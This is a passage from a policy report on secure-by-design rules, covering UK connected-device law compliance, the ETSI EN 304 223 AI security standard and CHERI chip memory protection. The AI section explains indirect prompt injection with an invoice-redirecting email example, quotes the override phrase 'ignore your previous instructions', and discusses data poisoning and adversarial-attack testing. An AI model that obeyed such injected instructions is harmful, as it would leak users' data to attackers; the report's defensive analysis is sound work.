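| Stated update period | 9 of 33 (27%) | No clear information for 34 (49%) |

Only 33 of the 394 manufacturers took part in the survey. Some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply, so those that took part may have been better prepared than the rest. The sample was also so small that, even if it had been random, the 52% result for passwords would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 35% and 67%. Leaving out the six companies that said the password duty was not relevant to them raises the share to 63%.

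The desk check doesn't depend on which companies agree to be interviewed, but it can only find what companies publish. That makes it less useful for checking passwords, but it suits the contact duty, because if a researcher can't find a company's contact, the company has probably failed to publish it properly, whatever it tells an interviewer. The lower figure for contacts is therefore the more believable of the two.

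For each duty, at least 85% of the surveyed companies thought it very or quite likely that they would comply by the deadline. They considered the duties generally straightforward, except the update period, which they found hard to promise when parts came from suppliers around the world. They also worried about the slightly different rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Their main complaint was that the law applied to anything on sale after the deadline, including stock made years earlier. Some companies expected to scrap products that they could not make compliant.

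### Compliance since April 2024

In the first days after the law took effect, SafeShark, a testing firm, found that 92 of the 124 products it checked (74%) did not meet the requirements. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reports that only 41% of manufacturers' websites had information on reporting vulnerabilities, and only a quarter of product websites stated the support date.

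The best evidence on what happened next comes from Panesar and colleagues, who checked 491 manufacturers in 2025. They found that 199 (40.5%) had a way for researchers to report flaws, and only 136 (27.7%) also told researchers when to expect a response. The UK law requires both, but the 27.7% is not a UK compliance rate because the sample includes companies that may sell nothing in Britain.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the law. The share of companies with a contact rose from 24.0% in 2023 to 35.6% in 2024, but it had been 27.1% in 2022 and fell in 2023 after the researchers greatly expanded their list of companies. Between 2022 and 2024 it rose by about four percentage points a year, much as it had before. The stricter test gives better evidence that the law had an effect. The share passing both parts more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and some of the new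 policies mention the PSTI Act by name. So many companies would have had little reason to publish response times in the same year unless something had prompted them.

The law seems to work best where a well-known shop has its own legal duties and a reputation to protect. The researchers looked at up to 15 popular manufacturers stocked by each of 15 retailers in several regions. At three UK retailers, every one of these manufacturers had a disclosure policy. Only 16 of the 68 companies new to the dataset had one. DSIT's study found that 88% of the brands it mapped were sold through online marketplaces, where small and short-lived sellers are harder to control.

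A policy on a website also does not show that anyone reads the reports, or that the manufacturer meets the password duty, which would have mattered most against Mirai. There is much less evidence on passwords. The six devices that van Harten and colleagues bought are encouraging, but they bought them in the Netherlands, where the UK law does not apply.

OPSS has probably collected better data. Its *Delivery Report 2025/26* records over 100 product assessments and checks on more than 200 manufacturers' disclosure policies, covering products such as smart locks, plugs and children's devices. Its account of this work does not give the share that passed. It says the year was spent supporting compliance and "building evidence for future enforcement". OPSS's two published lists of enforcement actions for April 2025 to March 2026 include orders against sellers of plywood, safety glass and baby toys,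 but none under the device law. The lists may be incomplete, since OPSS adds entries periodically, and it may have persuaded companies to fix problems without issuing an order. Still, two years after the duties took effect, there was little public sign that companies risked punishment for ignoring them.

This approach was deliberate. IASME's *One Year On* (2025) describes the regulator as encouraging businesses to seek guidance rather than immediately using its enforcement powers. IASME also said that manufacturers' statements of compliance had varied in reliability. It sells independent certification, so it has an interest in saying this, but the problem is plausible when companies assess themselves. Checking devices in bulk is also difficult. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) described the question of how to check compliance with the EU's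 rules for wireless devices as "neither openly addressed nor solved".

### Which weaknesses the duties cover

The checks so far measure paperwork and product features, not infections. Even with perfect compliance, attackers would still have many routes in, because the law directly addresses only one of the weaknesses they have used.

| Weakness | Example | What the three duties do |
|---|---|---|
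| One factory password for many units | Mirai's original list of 62 logins | Ban it in new products |
| A login service open to the whole internet | The Telnet service that Mirai looked for | Nothing; the guideline on attack surfaces stayed voluntary |
| A flaw in a network service | The router flaw of November 2016 | Make it easier to report, without requiring a fix |
| Missing or late updates | Many devices that Mirai infected | Tell buyers how long updates should last |
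| Weak security in the manufacturer's online service | Flaws in services behind household devices | Give researchers a contact, but set no standard for the service |

According to the Kaspersky research that DSIT cites, the two main ways to infect connected devices are cracking weak passwords and exploiting flaws in network services. The password duty addresses part of the first. The law protects against the second only if someone finds and reports the flaw, the manufacturer writes a fix, and the device installs it. The contact duty helps with reporting, but the law leaves the rest to the manufacturer, although the Deutsche Telekom case shows how much a quick patch can achieve.

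The last row of the table has become more important as devices rely more on remote services. Mondaq's *Malfunctioning machines to mandatory standards* (2026) connects Australia's new rules with recent vulnerabilities in household robots, security cameras and appliances, which exposed weaknesses in devices' identity checks and in cloud security. A unique password on a camera does not stop a stranger from viewing its feed through a fault in the manufacturer's servers.

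The law also doesn't cover the cameras and routers already in people's homes, because it applies only to products on sale. Those older devices may stay connected for years. And most of the devices that attack a British website may be abroad. In September 2016, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of Mirai's infections. The UK can't regulate a camera sold in Bogotá. It can make that camera safer only indirectly, if the manufacturer decides it is cheaper to run one production line with unique passwords than to run two lines. That becomes more likely as other countries adopt the same requirements, which Australia has done.

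## An AI baseline on the same pattern, requirement by requirement

As it had done for connected devices, the UK government wrote a short voluntary code for AI and took it to ETSI, which turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The AI requirements are still voluntary, unlike the three device duties that became law. Many AI requirements closely resemble device requirements, but those that deal with the model itself are much harder to check.

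### The case for a separate baseline

ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), starts from the claim that AI needs special attention because it differs from traditional software. Its examples are data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, differences in how organisations manage data, and "model obfuscation", which ETSI does not define. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, instead of typing them into the chat.

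DSIT also wants AI companies to follow its general codes for software and cyber governance, so it disagrees with Lai and Spring only about whether AI's extra problems deserve their own list.

DSIT commissioned research to support its case. A risk assessment found that different AI technologies face broadly similar threats, which supports having one list of requirements for all of them. It also identified 22 attacks on AI, but only a few had happened outside research. In a survey of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI. However, a company that covers AI under its ordinary security rules, an approach Lai and Spring would support, might give the same answer, which weakens the survey as evidence for DSIT's case.

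In the same survey, 39% of businesses did not expect AI companies to build in any particular security features, and another 33% were unsure. This finding is more persuasive, because buyers who don't know what to ask for put little pressure on sellers. Camera buyers had a similar problem. A published baseline gives buyers something to ask for, even if much of it is ordinary good practice.

### From guidelines to a European standard

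The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with CISA and other partners in November 2023, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. DSIT based a draft code of twelve principles on these guidelines. Between May and August 2024, it consulted on the draft and on its plan to turn the code into a global standard.

DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 that answered the main question, 80% supported the plan, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know. The 11% includes some who thought a new standard was unnecessary and others who wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. Between 83% and 90% of those who answered supported each of the twelve principles. People chose whether to respond, so these figures describe an interested group rather than the industry.

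DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models at the end of their life, partly because respondents had asked for it. It published the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* on 31 January 2025, with a separate implementation guide. That April, ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code. National standards bodies then considered the text, and ETSI adopted it as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025.

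The standard is 16 pages long and has 72 numbered provisions. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Forty-nine of the provisions contain a "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations. Most of the duties fall on developers and system operators. Some fall on "data custodians", who control data permissions and data integrity. One organisation can have several roles. For example, a bank that downloads and runs a model is a system operator, and if it fine-tunes the model it becomes a developer too.

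### The two standards side by side

The device standard, EN 303 645 (ETSI, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, 2020), has 13 headings. The AI standard has 13 principles, but they do not match those headings one to one.

| How the duty compares | Device standard (clause) | AI standard (principle) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | Manage reports of vulnerabilities (5.2) | Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (6) |
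| Almost unchanged | Least privilege, as part of minimising attack surfaces (5.6) | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems (2) |
| Almost unchanged | Store sensitive security parameters securely (5.4); communicate securely (5.5) | Protect confidential data and weights, and control access to them (5, 6) |
| Almost unchanged | Keep personal data secure (5.8) | Protect sensitive data, and tell users how the system uses and stores theirs (5, 10) |
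| Almost unchanged | Make systems resilient to outages (5.9) | Prepare and test recovery plans (5, 6) |
| Almost unchanged | Examine telemetry (5.10) | Log actions and monitor behaviour (12) |
| Almost unchanged | Make user data easy to delete (5.11) | Dispose of data and models securely (13) |
| Almost unchanged | Make installation and maintenance easy (5.12) | Give users guidance on configuration and use (10) |
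| Changed meaning | No universal default passwords (5.1) | Identify appropriate access controls (6) |
| Changed meaning | Keep software updated (5.3) | Provide patches where possible, and retest after major updates (11) |
| Changed meaning | Minimise exposed attack surfaces (5.6) | Manage the risks of functions that the system does not need (3) |
| Changed meaning | Ensure software integrity (5.7) | Publish fingerprints of model files (8) |
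| Changed meaning | Validate input data (5.13) | Check and clean data and inputs (5) |
| No device heading | None | Train staff in AI threats (1) |
| No device heading | None | Withstand adversarial attacks (2) |
| No device heading | None | Make human oversight possible (4) |
| No device heading | None | Re-run evaluations on released models (7) |
| No device heading | None | Record the sources of training data, and log changes to system prompts (8) |
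| No device heading | None | Test security before release (9) |

The duties that carry over apply to the organisation and the software around the model. An inspector can look for an AI company's disclosure policy on its website, as Panesar and colleagues do for device makers, although there is less agreement about what counts as a vulnerability in a model than in a device. Least privilege works as it does in Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example. An assistant that answers questions about a calendar needs permission to read it, but not to delete appointments or send email.

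Logging and disposal need a little more adjustment. The AI standard requires operators to log what the system and its users do so they can investigate incidents. The device requirement on deletion lets an owner wipe a camera before selling it, whereas the AI principle applies to a company transferring or retiring a model. In both cases, someone has to remove data before the product changes hands or goes out of use.

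### Duties that change meaning

A camera firmware update usually replaces the faulty code and leaves the rest alone, but retraining a model can change answers unrelated to the flaw. A shop's chatbot that gave correct refund advice before an update might give wrong advice after it. ETSI therefore recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test its security again, though the standard does not define "major". It also recommends that developers give operators early access, or keep versions separate, so that operators can see what has changed.

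Software integrity means that nobody has tampered with the code. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and altering even one weight changes it. A hospital that downloads a model can calculate the fingerprint of its copy and compare it with the published one. If they match, the hospital has the file that the developer released, but that file may still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

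A device maker reduces the attack surface by turning off network services the device doesn't need, such as Telnet on a camera. The closest AI provision deals with models that can do more than the product requires. ETSI's example is a model that accepts several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a product that uses only one. If the product uses only text, the developer can block image uploads to remove that route of attack. But a chatbot's main route of attack is the text box, which the developer can't close because people need it to use the product.

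The password rule loses much of its force when it is generalized for AI. The device version forbids shared default passwords, a specific and common mistake. Its nearest AI equivalent requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and identify appropriate ones, so an AI company could ship a product with a shared default password and argue that this was appropriate. Xu and colleagues found thousands of Ollama installations open to anyone on the internet, and a rule that AI servers must not accept unauthenticated requests by default would have been as easy to check as the password rule.

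### Duties with no device heading

The most distinctive new duty concerns training data. A developer that uses public data must document where the data came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection.

Suppose someone reveals that an attacker controlled a popular recipe website for three days in March and filled it with poisoned text. A developer that recorded when it copied each page can check whether it copied any from that site on those days. Without the dates, it could tell only that the site was among its sources. The records don't remove the poisoned text or show whether it affected the model.

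DSIT's 2024 draft required developers and those responsible for the data to validate that public training data would not compromise their security. The final standard requires only documentation, and explains that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". This is more realistic, because nobody can check billions of web pages for poisoned data without knowing what form it takes. But the duty now helps mainly with investigating poisoning, rather than preventing it.

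Developers and operators must also re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The equivalent for devices would be requiring every company that buys a security camera to repeat the manufacturer's tests. The requirement makes more sense for AI, because the buyer may use the model for something its developer never tested. A law firm that uses a general model to search confidential case files needs to know whether one client's details can appear in another client's answer, and it won't learn that from a general test of the model. But the standard does not specify which evaluations to repeat, and a small firm may not have the staff to choose them.

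A system prompt is a set of standing instructions for how a model should behave in a particular product. If a bank's prompt tells the chatbot to discuss balances only with customers who have logged in, deleting that instruction could cause a leak without any change to the program's code or the model's weights. A log of changes would show when the instruction was deleted. ETSI only recommends such a log, but another of its provisions requires an audit trail covering prompt management, so a company could reasonably be unsure how detailed its records have to be.

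### A password rule and an attack rule

The standards differ most clearly in what counts as a pass. StrictDoc's *ETSI EN 303 645 v2.1.1 (2020-06)* reproduces the device standard's rule that, once a device is out of its factory default state, each password must be unique to the device or defined by the user. If two new cameras arrive with the same working password, the product fails. The next provision requires some judgement, because the method of generating passwords has to reduce the risk of automated attacks, but an engineer can still calculate how many passwords the method could produce.

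Provision 5.1.2-2 of the AI standard requires developers and system operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", as well as unexpected inputs and system failures. It does not list the attacks or specify a number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate. It also leaves open whether a system withstands an attack if the model follows the attacker's instructions but can't do any damage. If that counts, a chatbot that can access only a branch's opening hours might meet the requirement even if it is easy to fool.

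More testing would not solve this without an agreed threshold. Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 attacks at random from a large collection, tries them on a chatbot, and none succeeds. By a common rule of thumb, she can be about 95% confident that the success rate across the whole collection is below 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3%. But if the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have this chance of succeeding at least once:

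1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A program can send 1,000 messages quickly unless the operator limits them. A real attacker also doesn't have to stick to the assessor's collection. A chatbot can therefore get a perfect score in the test even when a break-in is almost certain. The assessor could still use the result to compare two chatbots, or to show that one got worse after an update, but she would need a threshold to decide whether either complies.

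DSIT added this requirement after the consultation, at the suggestion of a few respondents. In the same revision, it cut back the testing provisions. According to DSIT, some respondents found them too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The draft had recommended red teaming. The final text doesn't mention it, but still requires security testing and recommends independent testers. DSIT had a fair reason for the change, but the final text sets a more ambitious goal and gives less guidance on how to show that a system has met it.

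### Input with a format and input without one

Device makers have to validate input data, which usually means checking it against a format that an engineer has written down. A thermostat might accept whole numbers from 5 to 30 and reject everything else, including a 900 or a fragment of program code sent by an attacker. An assessor can test this by sending values on both sides of each limit.

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model reads an email that contains the sentence "Please send the March invoices to our new accountant", followed by an address. This could be a genuine request from the finance director or an attempt to steal the invoices, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants. Rules about the permitted characters or length of a message can't distinguish the two, because the sentence is ordinary, well-formed English. A filter could block well-known attack phrases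 such as "ignore your previous instructions", but this sentence doesn't contain one.

The nearest provision in the AI standard requires developers, operators and data custodians to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs when they design the model. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. An assessor can confirm that a company's filter catches a set of examples, but not that it removes malicious content in general, because people can word the same request in an unlimited number of ways. Models also have trouble distinguishing instructions they should follow from text they should only read, which makes any malicious message the filter misses more dangerous.

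This problem does not affect all AI systems equally. A bank's fraud detector may receive only amounts, dates and merchant codes, and a program can check the format of each. An attacker might still find a combination of valid values that misleads the detector, but can't send it written instructions. A separate set of rules for systems that accept free text would have reflected this difference. The standard instead leaves indirect prompt injection to its general provisions. Its introduction names the attack, but none of the 72 provisions does, and none mentions agents, where the attack may do the most harm.

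### What ETSI concedes

Several provisions allow for problems that developers can't solve. Developers must provide security updates and patches "where possible", and must have contingency plans for when they can't. The standard does not specify when a patch counts as impossible. This might be only when nobody knows how to correct the behaviour, or whenever retraining would cost more than the developer wants to spend.

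The standard also sets no minimum period for updates and does not require developers to announce one. Developers must document their maintenance plans, but ETSI only recommends sharing them with system operators. A developer could therefore follow the standard and sell a model to a hospital without stating an update period, though British law requires a stated period even for a smart plug. This is one of the easiest device duties to copy and would not have required any progress in AI research.

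In Provision 5.1.3-4, ETSI asks readers to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after they have applied controls. DSIT's draft said only "a level of risk". ETSI doesn't say what the risk is higher than, but the comparison is probably with traditional software, as it is in the introduction. This is a striking admission in a baseline standard, and it doesn't fit well with how ETSI has promoted the document. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) quotes Scott Cadzow, chair of the responsible ETSI committee, as saying that organisations "can have full confidence" in resilient and secure AI systems as a result of the work. A buyer would do better to rely on the text of the standard than on that assurance.

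When a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the system operator, who must tell the users. The message should describe the risk and recommend a response. This is useful to operators because they can restrict the system's permissions or decide not to use it. It is less useful to a patient using a hospital chatbot, who can't redesign the system and may have no other way to book an appointment. Van Harten and colleagues found that device owners struggled to follow a simple instruction about passwords, so advice about prompt injection is unlikely to protect many people.

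Passing on warnings is better than hiding the problem. But the AI standard requires everyone, including end-users, to protect sensitive data such as training data, whereas the device code gave owners no duties. The standard counts both employees and consumers as end-users. The duty is reasonable for an employee who works with that data, but applying it to a member of the public departs from the central idea of secure by design.

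### Whether the provisions are too general

Many respondents to the consultation wanted more detail. DSIT asked whether the draft gave developers, operators and those in charge of data enough detail to improve security. Of the 107 who answered, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT described the 45% as a majority, but it was only the largest group. Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail and guidance.

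DSIT responded with the implementation guide and added no extra sub-provisions to the code, because it "did not want to make it prescriptive". It also removed fixed periods from the training requirements. The draft required organisations to review their security awareness material at least every six months, but the final standard only requires them to do so "regularly".

A good argument for this choice is that the same standard has to cover a hospital chatbot, a fraud detector and a model that generates video. A precise rule about prompts would be meaningless for the fraud detector, and a precise list of attacks could be out of date by the time ETSI approved it. The guide can give different advice for different cases and is easier to revise. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists some of the guide's worked examples, including a chatbot for health advice and appointments, a fraud detection system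 and a law firm that combines an openly available model with confidential casework.

Device standards are general too. According to BSI's *Consumer IoT*, a page from Germany's information security office, the device standard is generic enough to cover both a smart watch and a smart washing machine. The UK's code was also general, but the UK later made a precise law from it by choosing a few duties and rewriting them so that an inspector could check them.

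The same method would work for part of the AI standard. A legislator could require every AI company to publish a contact for vulnerability reports, release cryptographic hashes for the model files it shares, and explain how it uses customers' data. Outsiders could easily check all three. But such a law would mostly cover duties that AI shares with other software. The provision on adversarial attacks, one of the main reasons to have an AI baseline, would remain too vague to enforce. For devices, the duty that was easiest to check also addressed the most notorious attack, but the AI standard has no comparable duty.

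Issy Hall, a DSIT official, is more optimistic, and in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes the standard as turning secure by design principles into "clear, testable requirements". The requirements for the disclosure policy and the fingerprints are clear and testable, but the requirement to withstand attacks isn't, nor are several others that depend on words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate".

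DSIT also replaced one of the draft's more specific requirements with a recommendation to make human oversight possible. The draft had required developers and operators to put effective safeguards around a model's outputs using non-AI components. An assessor could at least have asked to see such a component and tested what it blocked. Some respondents had complained that this group of requirements was too burdensome.

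### How an assessor would judge conformity

ETSI refers readers to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating an AI system against the standard. That specification wasn't ready when ETSI adopted the standard. techUK, the British technology trade association, described it as still in development in a January 2026 note, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, and there has been no clear sign of its publication since.

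TS 104 216 will have to address the missing pass mark. It could name a set of attacks and a maximum success rate for each kind of system. That would make results comparable, but DSIT wanted to avoid that kind of prescription, and developers might train their models to resist little beyond the listed attacks. Or it could require companies only to show that they had carried out suitable tests and dealt with the results. Assessors could apply that consistently, but a company with adequate records could pass even if its system failed to withstand attacks. The second option seems more likely for a standard with so many duties to document and plan.

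The device standard requires a manufacturer to record a justification for every recommendation that it doesn't follow or considers irrelevant, and an annex provides a form for reporting on each provision. A buyer who reads the completed form can see what the manufacturer left out and why. The AI standard, EN 304 223, has no such form and requires a written justification only in particular cases, such as when an operator chooses a poorly documented model. Because 23 of its provisions are only recommendations, two companies could both claim to follow the standard while doing quite different things.

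Test results may also become outdated sooner for AI systems than for connected devices. A camera that passes in March will normally still pass in June if its firmware hasn't changed, but an AI system may have a new model, prompt and data by then. In January 2026, ETSI published another specification, TS 104 008, for automated and continuing assessment of AI systems because it considered audits at a single point in time "no longer sufficient" (ETSI, 2026). The specification covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security. Frequent testing can reveal that a system has become easier to attack, but someone still has to decide what level of vulnerability is unacceptable.

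For companies in the EU, meeting EN 304 223 may not be enough to satisfy the AI Act. ETSI says the standard can support the Act's security requirements and has published a document that maps one to the other, but the Estonian catalogue entry for the standard lists no directive or regulation behind it. A separate European standard on AI security, EN 18282, was still a draft in mid-2026, when DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offered it for sale.

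### Evidence of adoption

Most public evidence of adoption concerns standards bodies rather than companies. Estonia's national edition of ETSI's standard took effect at the end of December 2025, and Serbia published its edition in March 2026. These editions are weak evidence that anyone uses the standard, because national bodies routinely issue them once ETSI has adopted a European standard, and ETSI had set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for doing so.

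In a long article about the standard in May 2026, ETSI thanked the governments, companies and universities that helped to write the standard but didn't name any organisation that had adopted it. Nobody appears to have published a count of adopters, although DSIT said in 2024 that it intended to monitor how many organisations took up the code. Companies can download the standard for free and follow it without telling anyone, so it may have more users than the public record suggests. It is also early to judge adoption, since the device standard came out in June 2020 and IECEE's scheme, the main international certification system for electrical products, did not include it until August 2023.

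Other governments could speed this up. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* points out that Australia often adopts ETSI standards, as it did for its device rules. Large customers could act sooner than legislators. Hall suggests that organisations refer to the AI standard when they buy products. A health service, for example, could write the standard into its contracts, but it would have to specify which recommendations the supplier must follow and what the supplier's system must withstand.

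## Secure by design in chips, and the hardware under AI

The duties in ETSI's AI standard and the UK's device law all rely on people to carry them out. A chip designer can go further by building a processor that blocks a dangerous operation whatever program is running. Supporters regard this as the strongest form of secure by design, because a careless programmer can't reintroduce the flaw. But Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Becoming Core Part Of Chip Design* quotes Dan Walters of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, as saying that someone who compromises the hardware can take over a whole system even if its software is perfect. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018, showed that hardware designers make mistakes too.

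### Secure boot from a root of trust

A root of trust is a small hardware component whose correctness everyone assumes, and from which the rest of a device is checked. David Maidment of Arm told Semiconductor Engineering that it can provide trusted boot, cryptography, attestation and secure storage. Secure boot makes sure that a device starts only with software its maker has approved. In a security camera, it might work like this:

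1. Before selling the camera, the manufacturer creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which signs software, and permanently records a fingerprint of the public key, which checks signatures, in the chip.
2. When the owner switches the camera on, the processor runs a short program from read-only memory, which nobody can change.
3. This program fetches the next one, the bootloader, from ordinary storage, together with the public key and a signature. It checks the key against the fingerprint in the chip, then uses the key to check the signature.
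4. If both checks succeed, the bootloader runs and checks the operating system in the same way.
5. If a check fails, the camera stops or loads a recovery version.

An attacker who replaces the software in the camera's storage would need the manufacturer's private key to get the camera to run it. Many designs also keep a version counter in the chip, so the attacker can't load an old signed version with a known flaw.

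A signature shows who approved the software, but not whether the software is any good. Secure boot would not have stopped Mirai, which logged in to cameras that had already started normally. Secure boot also gives no protection if the manufacturer loses control of the private key. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, which makes chip design tools, still considers it part of the bare minimum for a secure device. He says an attacker might be able to reconfigure a device's other protections before it has started securely.

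### How CHERI checks every pointer

Secure boot decides which programs may start. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) limits the damage when an approved program contains a memory error.

Programs find their data through pointers. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is only a number giving an address in memory. If a program adds 20 to a pointer and writes to the resulting address, the processor usually carries out the write, whatever that memory is for.

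CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability. A capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it can reach, permissions such as reading or writing, and a validity bit (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026, *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*). A program can make a new capability only by narrowing one it already has. If an attacker overwrites a capability with other data, the processor clears the validity bit and the capability stops working.

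Suppose a program reserves a 16-byte buffer for a customer's name, starting at address 0x1000. Addresses are in hexadecimal, where 0x10 means 16, so the buffer runs from 0x1000 to 0x100F. Just after the buffer, a byte at 0x1014 records whether the customer is an administrator. The program lets customers correct one letter of their name, but the programmer forgot to check that the position they enter is inside the buffer. An attacker enters position 20, and the program tries to write 20 bytes past 0x1000, at 0x1014.

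On an ordinary processor, the attacker becomes an administrator. A CHERI processor first checks that the capability is valid and allows writing, which it does. It then checks the bounds:

0x1000 ≤ address < 0x1010

Since 0x1014 is outside this range, the processor raises an exception instead of performing the write. The programmer's mistake is still there, but an attacker can now use it only to cause a crash, perhaps.

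This works only if the bounds fit the buffer. Many fast programs reserve one large block of memory and divide it up themselves. Meignan--Masson and colleagues found that each piece keeps a capability for the whole block by default, so the write to 0x1014 would succeed. They had to change such programs so that each one narrows the capability whenever it hands out a piece.

CHERI can also divide a program into compartments, so that a flaw in the part that reads images, for example, doesn't expose the part that stores passwords. This applies least privilege inside a single program. Researchers have since used the idea of narrow, unforgeable permissions for AI agents. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) reports that compartments are less mature than CHERI's memory protection.

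### What CHERI prevents

The Cambridge team that developed CHERI with the US research institute SRI International has unusually strong evidence for the design itself. Watson, Moore and colleagues report in *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* that they produced a machine-checked proof covering the full 60,000-line definition of the prototype's instruction set. The proof shows that the design meets goals such as confining malicious code, but not that every program uses the design well.

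Estimates of how many real flaws CHERI would stop are less certain. Watson and colleagues cited two studies of past vulnerabilities, which estimated that CHERI would stop more than 67% of those in Microsoft's products and 74% of those in open-source desktop software. They added that these claims still needed testing on real hardware.

Officials have since used a 70% figure inconsistently. DSIT's research says CHERI addresses up to 70% of known common vulnerabilities. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), written for UKRI, the UK's public research funder, says CHERI can mitigate 70% of known memory safety vulnerabilities, and that these make up around 70% of all reported vulnerabilities. If both of the report's figures are right, CHERI would mitigate 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of all reported vulnerabilities.

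The share of flaws that involve memory safety also depends on the software. Meignan--Masson and colleagues used a language model to classify ten years of reports about seven open-source databases, and found that only 7.8% of the bugs and vulnerabilities involved memory safety. They present this as a rough estimate, and security-sensitive reports for MySQL, one of the seven, are not public.

Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, is more sceptical. Faily works at the UK's defence laboratory, which gave 15 teams up to a year to move software to CHERI. He concluded that, by default, CHERI appears to mitigate only two of the weaknesses in a current top-ten list. CHERI can't prevent faulty logic or poor access control, and by default it doesn't protect against use-after-free errors, which were at the top of the list.

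A use-after-free flaw occurs when a program frees a piece of memory but keeps a pointer to it. If the system then uses that memory for another customer's record, the old pointer can still read the record while staying within its bounds. To prevent this, the system has to find and cancel old capabilities, which takes time. *CHERI-D* (2026) compared two ways of doing so on a prototype running the database SQLite, and measured average slowdowns of 6% and 7%, with the worst phases slowing by about a third. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes CHERIoT, a version for small devices that has this protection built in.

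Stopping a program can also cause harm. UKRI and DSIT both cite the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which cost an estimated $5.4 billion, as an example of the damage memory errors can do. A security program tried to read outside its memory and crashed millions of Windows computers. CHERI would have blocked the read by raising an exception, but without code to handle it, the computers might have crashed anyway. Faily warns that this could be a safety hazard in some systems.

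### What it costs in speed and code

Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested CHERI on Morello, a prototype processor from Arm. They report slowdowns of 20–60% overall, with wide variation between programs. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, slowed by 5% on average, while LevelDB, another database, slowed by 53%.

Much of the difference comes from pointers, which take up twice as much space under CHERI. Half as many therefore fit in the cache, the small, fast store where the processor keeps recently used data. This barely slows a program that reads long runs of data, but one that follows one pointer after another, as LevelDB does when it searches for a record, has to wait for slower memory more often. Morello is a research prototype, so a commercial chip might perform better.

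Adapting a program often requires few changes. The researchers added 140 lines to Redis and removed 33, out of 281,000. One of Faily's teams adapted a library of 216,650 lines by changing 39 lines and adding ten to the build tools. But finding the right lines can take a long time. A common build tool also caused a problem because it uses the size of pointers to determine whether a computer is 32-bit or 64-bit, and it couldn't handle 128-bit pointers.

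Programs also depend on other people's code. Meignan--Masson and colleagues couldn't move MySQL at all, because it uses the encryption library OpenSSL, which had no version for CHERI's full protection. Faily's teams ran into missing packages, outdated instructions and unreliable tools.

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) is a less demanding alternative to CHERI that companies can already buy. It puts one of 16 tags on each piece of memory and on the pointers to it, and blocks access if the tags differ. Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 10%, with almost no changes outside the code that allocates memory. Because there are only 16 tags, a wrong pointer will sometimes match by chance. An attacker who can keep trying may eventually get through MTE, while CHERI's bounds check gives the same result every time.

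### Sixteen years without a mass market

Cambridge and SRI started work on CHERI in 2010 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Arm joined them in 2014. The UK government launched its Digital Security by Design programme in 2019 with £70 million of public money and expected industry to contribute £117 million. Arm released the Morello board in 2022 for companies and universities to experiment with.

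In its July 2025 evaluation, UKRI judged the programme a success against its initial objectives for activities and outputs. Private co-investment reached £238 million, twice the target. But no live product used the technology, so it had not yet reduced cyber attacks. The plan had been for Arm to adopt CHERI in a standard design, which would bring it to the main phone operating systems. UKRI now considers that unlikely in the medium term, because updating all the existing software would cost too much without demand from a major phone or software company.

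DSIT's research explains why that demand hasn't appeared. Hardware companies won't make a chip until there is software for it, and software companies are waiting for the chip. Consumers don't ask for either because they are largely unaware of the risk. On a phone chip, CHERI also has to compete for space with features that buyers can see. The camera makers who shipped shared passwords faced the same weak demand, but a new password system cost them far less than a new processor architecture, and no law requires CHERI.

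Small embedded devices are a more likely starting point for CHERI, because their processors are simpler and many products have little old software to update. DSIT's *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025) offered up to £3 million to companies developing CHERI chips, and up to £1.5 million for a contractor to help find the first customers. Ravishankar's *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (2026) reports that the contractor, PA Consulting, had four projects ready to begin in April 2026, including one to put CHERI into controllers that adjust electricity use. Ravishankar found that adoption moves fastest when a customer already plans to replace equipment.

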